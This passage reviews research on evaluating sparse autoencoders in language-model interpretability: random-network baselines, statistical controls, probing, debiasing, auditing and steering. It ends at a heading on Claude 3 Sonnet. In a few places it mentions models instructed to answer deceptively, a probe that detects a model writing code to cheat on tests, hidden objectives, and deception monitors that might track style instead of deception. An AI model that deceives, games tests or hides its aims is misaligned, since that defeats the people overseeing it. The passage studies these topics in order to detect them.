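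The researchers trained four kinds of SAE on this data, including the TopK design that Makelov and colleagues used. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch, so the number can vary between activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries. All four had the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network. The measure of reconstruction was explained variance,

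1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones.)

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
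|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

The three SAEs that recovered almost nothing when features were equally frequent still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71%, although TopK recovered several times as many features as the others. Explained variance therefore did not indicate which dictionary was closest to the true features. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features leaves fewer alternative solutions for it to find.

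When feature frequencies were unequal, the SAEs recovered a low percentage of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. Under the distribution used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. A dictionary can therefore capture many of the feature occurrences in the activations while missing most of the features. This is a serious problem mainly for someone looking for a rare mechanism.

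Real features are also correlated, unlike the synthetic ones in the first test. The researchers repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that includes correlations. TopK again did best. The other designs explained 77% to 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.31 to 0.50. Neither test can show whether a network uses the recovered features, because the activations don't come from a network. Testing that requires toy models with a known mechanism.

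### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary SAEs, which learn both their encoder and their decoder, with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
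- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what triggers each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

The dictionaries had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

The researchers computed four scores, starting with explained variance. For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features and then judged, for each feature, which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the feature whose average activity differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a probe on that feature alone. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both tests.

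The fourth score comes from RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark for causal editing. Suppose a model correctly completes sentences about which country Paris is in and what language its people speak. The researcher uses the SAE to encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of the feature strengths from Tokyo to Paris, and decodes the result back into the network. A trained mask selects which features to copy. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete the sentence about language with "French". The score is the average of how often the target attribute changes ("cause") and how often the other attributes stay the same ("isolation").

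These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active features:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On auto-interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

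The paper's abstract states that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The best baseline score for probing came from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the best for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing.

The paper's significance tests also show a larger gap than the word "match" implies. They cover two SAE designs, three layers and five versions of the baselines, or 30 comparisons per score. The trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so the nonsignificant comparisons are weak evidence that there is no difference. On editing, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the fully frozen baselines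 in 20 of 24 comparisons, but in none of the six against the soft-frozen decoder.

The editing score also has a high baseline, because an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. One of the frozen dictionaries for Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. At that layer and at layer 19 of Gemma, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The trained SAEs had barely any editing effect there, so it means little that random ones scored about the same. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative. There, the frozen decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over 0.5, the frozen encoder about two thirds, and the soft-frozen decoder all of it.

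The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for auto-interpretability because the score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the other two baselines both have trained encoders. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Some high-scoring features in the restricted dictionaries seemed to have abstract meanings, such as future deadlines or words for kindness. This shows that a convincing example is easy to find among thousands of features, but not that the average score is insensitive to learning.

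### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

Since the soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that comes closest to trained SAEs, it matters how random it is. Let r be a direction's random starting point and u any feature direction orthogonal to it, both of length one. The direction

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the constraint allows it. Its similarity with u is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so v has learned a great deal about u. Several directions can also lean towards the same feature. If five of them have unrelated starting points, their sum has a similarity of about 0.86 with u, because the parts along u add up faster than the random parts do. The RAVEL mask can copy many features at once, so an edit could exploit this.

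Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of being able to represent an arbitrary feature direction. That figure is for exact alignment, but a partial alignment of 0.6 is still possible for every feature.

They also tried tighter constraints. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can turn by at most 18 degrees, and its similarity with a chosen orthogonal feature can reach only about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but editing still scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 when directions were frozen at the same kind of random start. The researchers take the stability under tighter constraints as evidence that the score is insensitive to learned directions. But most of the gap between frozen and trained directions closed as soon as the directions could turn slightly, so small learned turns may also provide much of what the editing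 test needs. Their observations of ordinary training fit either interpretation. After 5% of the training of a JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions were still close to their starting points.

SAE features might be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. The researchers test this possibility with probes that use five features. The best frozen baselines were 3% to 8% behind the trained SAEs, which the researchers count as evidence against it. However, in five of the six comparisons, the gap was wider with five features than with one, which slightly favours it.

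Another of their inferences is harder to accept. Frozen TopK dictionaries scored close to trained ones on Gemma, and they conclude that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setup was simple. But if these scores cannot show whether a dictionary has recovered the true features, similar scores for frozen and trained dictionaries cannot show that TopK failed to recover them. Their overall conclusion is more careful, describing the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score.

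### Scores on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network under study instead of the dictionary. They used Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared five versions:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
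- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that nothing links two occurrences of the same word

The researchers trained SAEs on several layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. They used Llama-3.1-70B to describe each feature and then to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated it.

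In many settings, SAEs trained on random networks got auto-interpretability scores about as high as SAEs trained on real ones, and both scored far above the control. Using ten times as much training data did not change this pattern in the models where the researchers tried it. The score was also a poor guide to the quality of an SAE. For the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE deliberately limited to four active features at a time was clearly worse at reconstruction but scored similarly.

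One explanation is that the sparse structure comes from the text. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z is still as sparse, so an SAE can still find it. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks could also make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

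In one of their examples, an SAE feature from layer 20 of a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Llama described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The feature is a real property of the activations, even though the description is wrong and the network learned nothing.

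To look for differences that the average score might hide, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, most features responded to one token or a few, at every layer. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers. The largest trained model, unlike its random versions, also had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Averaging these with simple single-word features conceals the difference.

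An earlier version of the paper suggested that SAEs may offer only limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The current version claims only that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found complex learned computations, even if it has.

The experiment supports the narrower claim. If a score is equally likely with or without learned structure, observing it should neither raise nor lower anyone's confidence that the structure exists. A researcher who relied on the score has lost that evidence but hasn't gained any that the features are false. A trained network can use a feature for the word "small" even if that feature also appears in a random network.

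Random networks also have a causal structure. Their later layers depend on their earlier ones, so removing the "Stark" feature would probably change the output, even though that output is meaningless. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore helps separate what training added from what was already there, but it doesn't identify which features the trained network uses.

### The dead salmon

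*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to track the people's emotions. The error came from testing many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives.

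The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% level, and a correction for multiple tests would remove such results. But a probe could also predict the sentiment better than chance, and a correction would not remove that result. Words carry sentiment, and a random network passes on information about words, so the probe's success is real but should not be credited to something the network learned.

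The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. Let T be the result of the analysis, such as a probe's accuracy. With B randomised copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as high as in the trained network) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to reach the 5% level.

The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 randomised copies. For sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer of the trained network did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. For the locations of places in a small Pythia model, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last layers of the trained model were clearly above that. The layers that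 did not significantly beat the randomised copies still contain information about sentiment or parts of speech, but the test gives no evidence that training added to what the words already supply.

Other controls include randomising a single block of layers, which tests whether that block matters, and shuffling the labels, which tests whether the result depends on the concept at all. The paper describes such tests as a low bar, and its demonstrations cover only probes. The closest experiments on SAEs are by Heap and colleagues, but they compare average scores and do not test individual features.

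### Controlling false discoveries

A large dictionary makes the salmon's problem worse, since tens of thousands of features give many chances for an accidental correlation. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, an existing statistical method that gives each feature its own random control. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other features, but the procedure that generates it never uses the labels, so it cannot add any information about them. A regression then predicts the label from all the features and knockoffs together. For each feature, the statistic

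W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

should be large and positive if the feature matters. If it doesn't matter, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are accidental. To keep false discoveries to 10%, the method uses the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

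Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for the smallest Pythia model against the sentiment labels of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 features, which means at most 11 had equally strong negative values.

The paper concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. The 10% limit is an average over many repetitions, so it does not guarantee that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false discoveries. The limit also assumes a good statistical model of the features, but the knockoffs came from a Gaussian model, which is a poor fit for quantities that are often exactly zero.

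Even with a perfect model, the test would show only that a feature is associated with the sentiment labels, because the experiment includes no interventions. The test can shorten a long list of candidates before a more demanding causal test.

### Variables that inputs do not describe

Random controls show when a score is too easy to achieve. But a variable that the network does use can also get a bad auto-interpretability score. A loop counter in an ordinary program shows how this could happen. Suppose a program repeats an operation ten times and counts the repetitions in a variable i. The program depends on i, and setting it to 9 too early would make the loop stop too soon. But the moments when i equals 3 have nothing in common in the input, because they come after the third repetition whatever data the program is working on.

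If a network had a feature like this, the passages that activated it most would look unrelated. A language model would write a vague description of them and then predict the feature's activity badly. On the measurements Heap and colleagues used, the counter would resemble their control's features, which were active on many different tokens and had low scores. Someone who kept only high-scoring features would discard the counter along with the noise, and might keep the "Stark" feature from a random network.

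A one-sentence label might be too short to describe a counter in terms of the network's inputs. Such a description always exists in principle, because a network without random sampling computes every internal value from its input, but it might have to retrace everything the network had computed up to that point. This argument concerns what the score can detect and doesn't establish how many such variables language models have. A researcher who suspects that a feature is a counter can test it without describing the inputs, since setting it to a later value should make the network finish early.

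## Usefulness in classification, debiasing and auditing

Random controls can show that a score is too easy to achieve, but they don't provide a better one. Researchers who apply the usefulness standard measure how well SAEs perform on practical tasks compared with the best other methods. They reason that if SAE features are close to the concepts a network uses, the features should help people do better at these tasks.

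### SAE features as classifiers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan or whether one sentence entails another. For each task, they ran Google's Gemma-2-9B on the texts and trained probes on the layer 20 activation at the last token.

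An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The researchers expected this restriction to help when training data is scarce or unreliable, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs is less able to fit chance patterns in the training set.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and once with SAE probes added. This imitates someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. If SAE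 probes are useful, adding them should raise the test AUC.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task and balanced classes, an SAE probe performed best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAEs also gave no advantage when the training data was reduced to as few as two examples, or when one class was much rarer than the other. Flipping up to half of the training labels made the validation data unreliable for choosing a method, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no benefit.

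An earlier report by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but on a single dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a standard probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline. Kantamneni's group had earlier published a more favourable account of its work, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the later results as substantially more negative.

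### New languages and new jailbreaks

Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes on inputs that differed from the training data. They tested this on eight of their tasks by translating the texts, changing how names were written, replacing historical figures with cartoon characters or using harder versions of the task.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not show that it depended on the language. They also used a language model to remove features that looked irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUC on two tasks by 0.02 and 0.05, much less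 than the probes had lost on the new inputs, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in user prompts. A prompt with harmful intent counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks absent from training. They also included harmful-looking text with an innocent instruction, such as a request to put the text in capitals, so a probe could not succeed just by spotting alarming words.

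An ordinary linear probe on a chat version of Gemma-2-9B was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. No single SAE feature matched it, although some came close after Smith and colleagues trained the SAEs further on conversations. Probes that used five or more SAE features were almost perfect on prompts like the training data, but did worse than the linear probe on the new ones. The team had expected the linear probe to transfer less well, because it has more inputs and so more opportunities to learn accidental patterns. They decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other groups' reported failures on other tasks.

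SAEs did help both groups find faults in their data. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a feature with an AUC of 0.82 responded mostly to punctuation. This led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Smith and colleagues similarly noticed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, and they corrected this before comparing the probes. The correction may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. But Kantamneni and colleagues later found the punctuation problem without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most.

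A third example seems more favourable to SAEs, though the evidence is mixed. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often disagreed with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. The researchers had three language models vote on the correct labels. The feature was much more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences but about equally accurate on the whole test set, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Part of its advantage on the mislabelled ones may be that it agreed less with the original labels, whether they were right or wrong.

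### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features to change a classifier that already existed. Their method first estimates how much each feature contributes to the output. Let m be a measure of the output, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and let a be a feature's strength. The indirect effect of the feature is

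IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where a′ is its strength on a contrasting input, or zero if there isn't one. Running this intervention separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated it by multiplying the change in a by the slope of m with respect to a. They averaged the slope over ten steps between the two values, since the slope at the starting point underestimated some effects in the early layers. The features with the largest estimated effects, and the connections between them, make up the circuit.

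The first test was on verb agreement, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 parts of the circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage because some of those parts are error terms rather than features. Error terms hold whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can include a great deal of information. Removing them from the model's main stream of activations severely damaged performance.

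The researchers ran a practical test of their procedure, SHIFT, on short professional biographies. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The usual remedy is to add examples that separate gender from profession, such as male nurses, but the researchers used none. They found the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier, read examples of where each was active, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They then set those 55 to zero and retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

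The table shows results for Pythia on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
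| 55 random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons most tied to gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier was about as good as one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons instead of features worked less well, even though that method had the unfair advantage of using the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. Results for the larger Gemma-2-2B were similar after retraining, although removing the features without retraining left its worst-group accuracy at only 50%.

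This is causal evidence, because removing these features changed what the classifier relied on, while removing random ones did not. But the researchers had attached the classifier to Pythia themselves, so the experiment shows which features carried gender information to that classifier, not whether Pythia uses them to predict text.

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* questions whether the task needed an SAE. Deleting gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" from the training biographies, then training an ordinary probe on layer 1 of Pythia, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. The post also shows that much of SHIFT's effect came from features at the start of the network, where activations represent only individual words. Removing the ten features there gave 72.3% worst-group accuracy, while removing the other 45 gave 58.5%.

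The biography test was meant to show both whether SHIFT works as intended and whether it beats simpler methods. According to a reply to the post, SHIFT works as intended, since the classifier did not recover the gender information from what remained, but it doesn't beat simpler methods on this task. The reply accepts that SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deleting words fails. Its remaining advantage is that it can reveal an unwanted pattern nobody has noticed, whereas someone has to know about gender before deleting gendered words.

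The 55 features have the same effects on the classifier whether or not anyone has thought of deleting words, so the simpler method does not make the causal finding false. Usefulness, however, depends on which alternatives are available, so a feature can become less useful without any change in the network.

More recently, *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) tested whether removing SAE features from Gemma-2-9B could reduce the model's own stereotypes about race, gender and profession without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. Removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced the stereotypes and left the model's accuracy at recognising names intact. Deleting words would be a poor substitute, because the aim is to keep the demographic information and only stop the model from using it to stereotype.

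### Searching for a hidden objective

Investigating an unfamiliar model seems a more natural use for SAEs, since the investigator doesn't know in advance which concept to train a probe for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others ran an auditing exercise in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. SAE-based methods initially appeared to be the strongest tools, but Marks later listed the exercise among several cases in which a simpler method was competitive. The simpler method here was semantic search, which finds passages by similarity of meaning without examining the network's activations.

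Marks concludes from such cases that the task was a weaker test of SAEs than it had seemed, and that any kind of interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than he had thought. For the auditing exercise, he puts almost all the weight on the second conclusion, because the training data turned out to be easier to understand without interpretability than expected. Smith and colleagues still list auditing among the few promising uses of SAEs, and remain optimistic about using SAEs to form hypotheses about puzzling behaviour. Such a hypothesis can be useful even if the feature that suggested it has no causal role, as long as someone then tests it by other means.

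### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

The features that make a probe accurate may differ from the ones that drive the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They gave the chat version of Gemma-2-9B factual statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe achieved an AUC of 0.98 using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

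The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. The probe multiplies the activation h by a fixed direction w. Since the SAE approximates h as a sum of directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, the probe's output is approximately

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

The first ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The second used how steeply M changes when fᵢ changes slightly, averaged over the statements, where M = logit(True) − logit(False) is the logit difference between the two answers. The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, which is well above the two or three expected by chance but a small share of either list.

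Next, they ablated features by subtracting their contributions fᵢdᵢ from the activation, and counted how often the model's answer changed. Each set had 16 features, and the table averages five runs. "Shared" features rank high on both lists, and the "mask" is explained below. The last column shows how much the probe's output shifted relative to its normal value.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Shift in probe output |
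|---|---|---|
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Steepest effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the shared features, but changed half as many answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction is causally relevant, but alignment with it is a poor way to find the SAE features responsible for this effect.

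One reason is that alignment ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 5 adds 1. The learned mask took both quantities into account and selected the features that contributed most to the probe's output. These features changed more of the model's answers than any other set in the table, although the mask was trained only to reproduce the probe's output, not the model's answers. The mismatch therefore concerns features chosen by alignment alone, and the experiment doesn't show that a probe is a bad guide to causes.

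Tiwari and colleagues found that the model still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation, so the changed answers were not nonsense. Ablating the shared features removed 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the aligned ones, so the shared set's larger effect did not come from removing more of the activation. The SAE's reconstructions were also fairly close to the real activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. When the researchers chose features using half of the data and ablated them on the other half, the order of the sets stayed the same but the gap shrank. The shared set changed 12.2% of answers, and an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The paper's most striking figure, 27%, comes from a larger set of 54 shared features, tested on data that the researchers had also used to choose them.

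The checks do not establish what the shared features represent. In a run on 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The researchers take this consistent direction as a sign of causal control. The raw counts exaggerate the consistency, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements before the ablation. The ablation changed 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" ones, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results are consistent with features that carry evidence that a statement is true, but also with features that merely incline the model to say "True". The researchers could distinguish between these by asking whether each statement is false, since evidence of truth should then favour the answer "False".

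They also tried the method on a second probe, which detects when another model, Qwen3-8B, writes code to cheat on tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the signal the probe relied on, and ablating SAE features had almost no effect on how the probe classified the real activations. The researchers stopped there and rightly did not conclude that the signal has no causal role, because ablating SAE features cannot test the role of something the SAE leaves out. The main result still rests on a single model, layer, SAE and task.

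### Judging interpretability by proxy tasks

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for judging interpretability in general by practical results. As Joshi and colleagues summarise the proposal, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and measure progress by behaviour on those tasks. Internal measures such as reconstruction error and auto-interpretability scores would not count as progress by themselves.

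Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, gave similar reasons for their project. Many of the field's goals, such as debugging strange behaviour or detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, may require only an approximate understanding of the network. If SAEs will eventually help with such goals, they should already make something possible that was not possible before. To test this fairly, researchers need a task they can describe without mentioning interpretability, and they need to make a serious attempt to solve it by other means.

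The group does not claim that a feature is real because it is useful, which makes their position hard to attack on philosophical grounds. They say that current SAEs are far from finding a definitive set of concepts inside the model, and that it is unclear whether such a set exists. They would have taken success on a task to mean that the technique was worth developing further. The weakest step in their argument is the assumption that a tool that will be useful later must already be useful. A method might be useless for a task when it captures a quarter of the relevant signal, but excellent once it is improved to capture all of it.

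Joshi and colleagues object that the criterion depends on an assumption it was supposed to avoid. Researchers care about a proxy task because they expect success on it to carry over to the real goal, but several internal explanations may account for that success, and some of them predict failure on the goal. Success justifies the larger conclusion only if the evidence rules out those explanations. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, steering directions that become unreliable on new inputs, and SAE probes that fail under distribution shift. They attribute the probes' failure to training data that left open which features would generalise.

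A monitor for deception might work because it tracks deception or because it tracks a writing style that accompanied deception in the training examples. Success on a proxy task in the same style doesn't favour either explanation. A test in a new style is more informative, because a monitor that tracks style would probably fail it.

The two sides also overlap in this example, because a proxy task with carefully chosen new conditions can exclude rival explanations without identifying the network's true variables. Smith and colleagues' linear probe handled unseen jailbreaks almost perfectly even though its direction may mix many concepts. Elsewhere in the same paper, Joshi and colleagues allow for this by arguing that different tasks need different amounts of identification. Classification requires only that a straight boundary can still separate the classes, while editing one piece of knowledge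 requires isolating an individual component.

Their diagnosis of the SAE probes is less convincing. The logistic regression probes used the same labelled examples as the SAE probes and generally transferred better, so ambiguity in those examples cannot be the whole explanation. In the "living room" case, the SAE feature was specific to some languages, and a classifier built on that feature alone could not detect the French phrase.

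The objection matters most when researchers can't test in advance the conditions in which a monitor will finally be used. Marks gives the example of a model that might answer with either what it believes or what it thinks its human overseer believes. If the overseer is always right in the available data, the two kinds of model behave identically there, and no proxy task built from that data can distinguish them. He thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in problems like this. A participant in the discussion asks whether such problems will arise, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data. If they can collect such data, the pragmatic approach doesn't need a theory of the network's true variables. Otherwise, they have to examine the mechanism or accept that they don't know why the monitor works.

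### True but useless, useful but not true

A feature can be correct even if it fails at a task. Marks argues that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, probes on a few of its features might generalise no better than ordinary probes. Suppose a network has a separate variable for each of 20 equally common kinds of harmful request, and an SAE finds all of them. A classifier that uses one of these features detects 5% of harmful requests, and one that uses five detects 25%. A linear probe can add up all 20 variables, so it would outperform both classifiers even though every SAE feature was correct. Kantamneni and colleagues accept a version of this point, saying that the network's true representations might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

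Another possibility, raised by a commenter on Smith and colleagues' post, is that the network uses a concept that differs slightly from the benchmark's definition of harmful intent, and that the SAE has found the network's concept exactly. The SAE feature would then predict the benchmark's labels less well than a trained probe, but predict the network's behaviour better. The commenter suggests testing how well SAEs predict that behaviour, such as whether the network will refuse a request.

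In the same exchange, Nanda replies that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. He would have been satisfied if they had come close to linear probes, and he takes a large gap to mean either that the SAEs are poor or that harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts. He also stresses that he lost confidence in SAEs because of a combination of problems, including failures on other tasks, known defects in the features and the scarcity of convincing successes. This is a reasonable basis for deciding what to work on, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular feature is real, because each of those failures has explanations that are compatible with the feature being real.

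Success on a task can also mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that could pick out headlines from the years of the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, but it responded to strings of numbers, so judging it by its score would have given the wrong meaning. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an intervention succeeds too. A neuron controls whether a translation model chooses the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Changing the neuron changes the translation, so it has a causal role, but "doctor" and "male" describe its activity equally well. If it responds to "doctor", the model is choosing gender by profession, and if it responds to "male", the model is only carrying over the gender it was given. A sentence about a male nurse or a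 female doctor could show which description is right, but more sentences like those in the training data could not.

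## Steering: Golden Gate Claude and later tests

Even a successful intervention can leave a feature's meaning unclear, as with the neuron that might respond to "doctor" or to "male". Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless offered steering as evidence for their feature labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models, and amplified single features to see whether the output changed as the labels implied. In their best-known result, amplifying a feature made the model claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

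### Clamping a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

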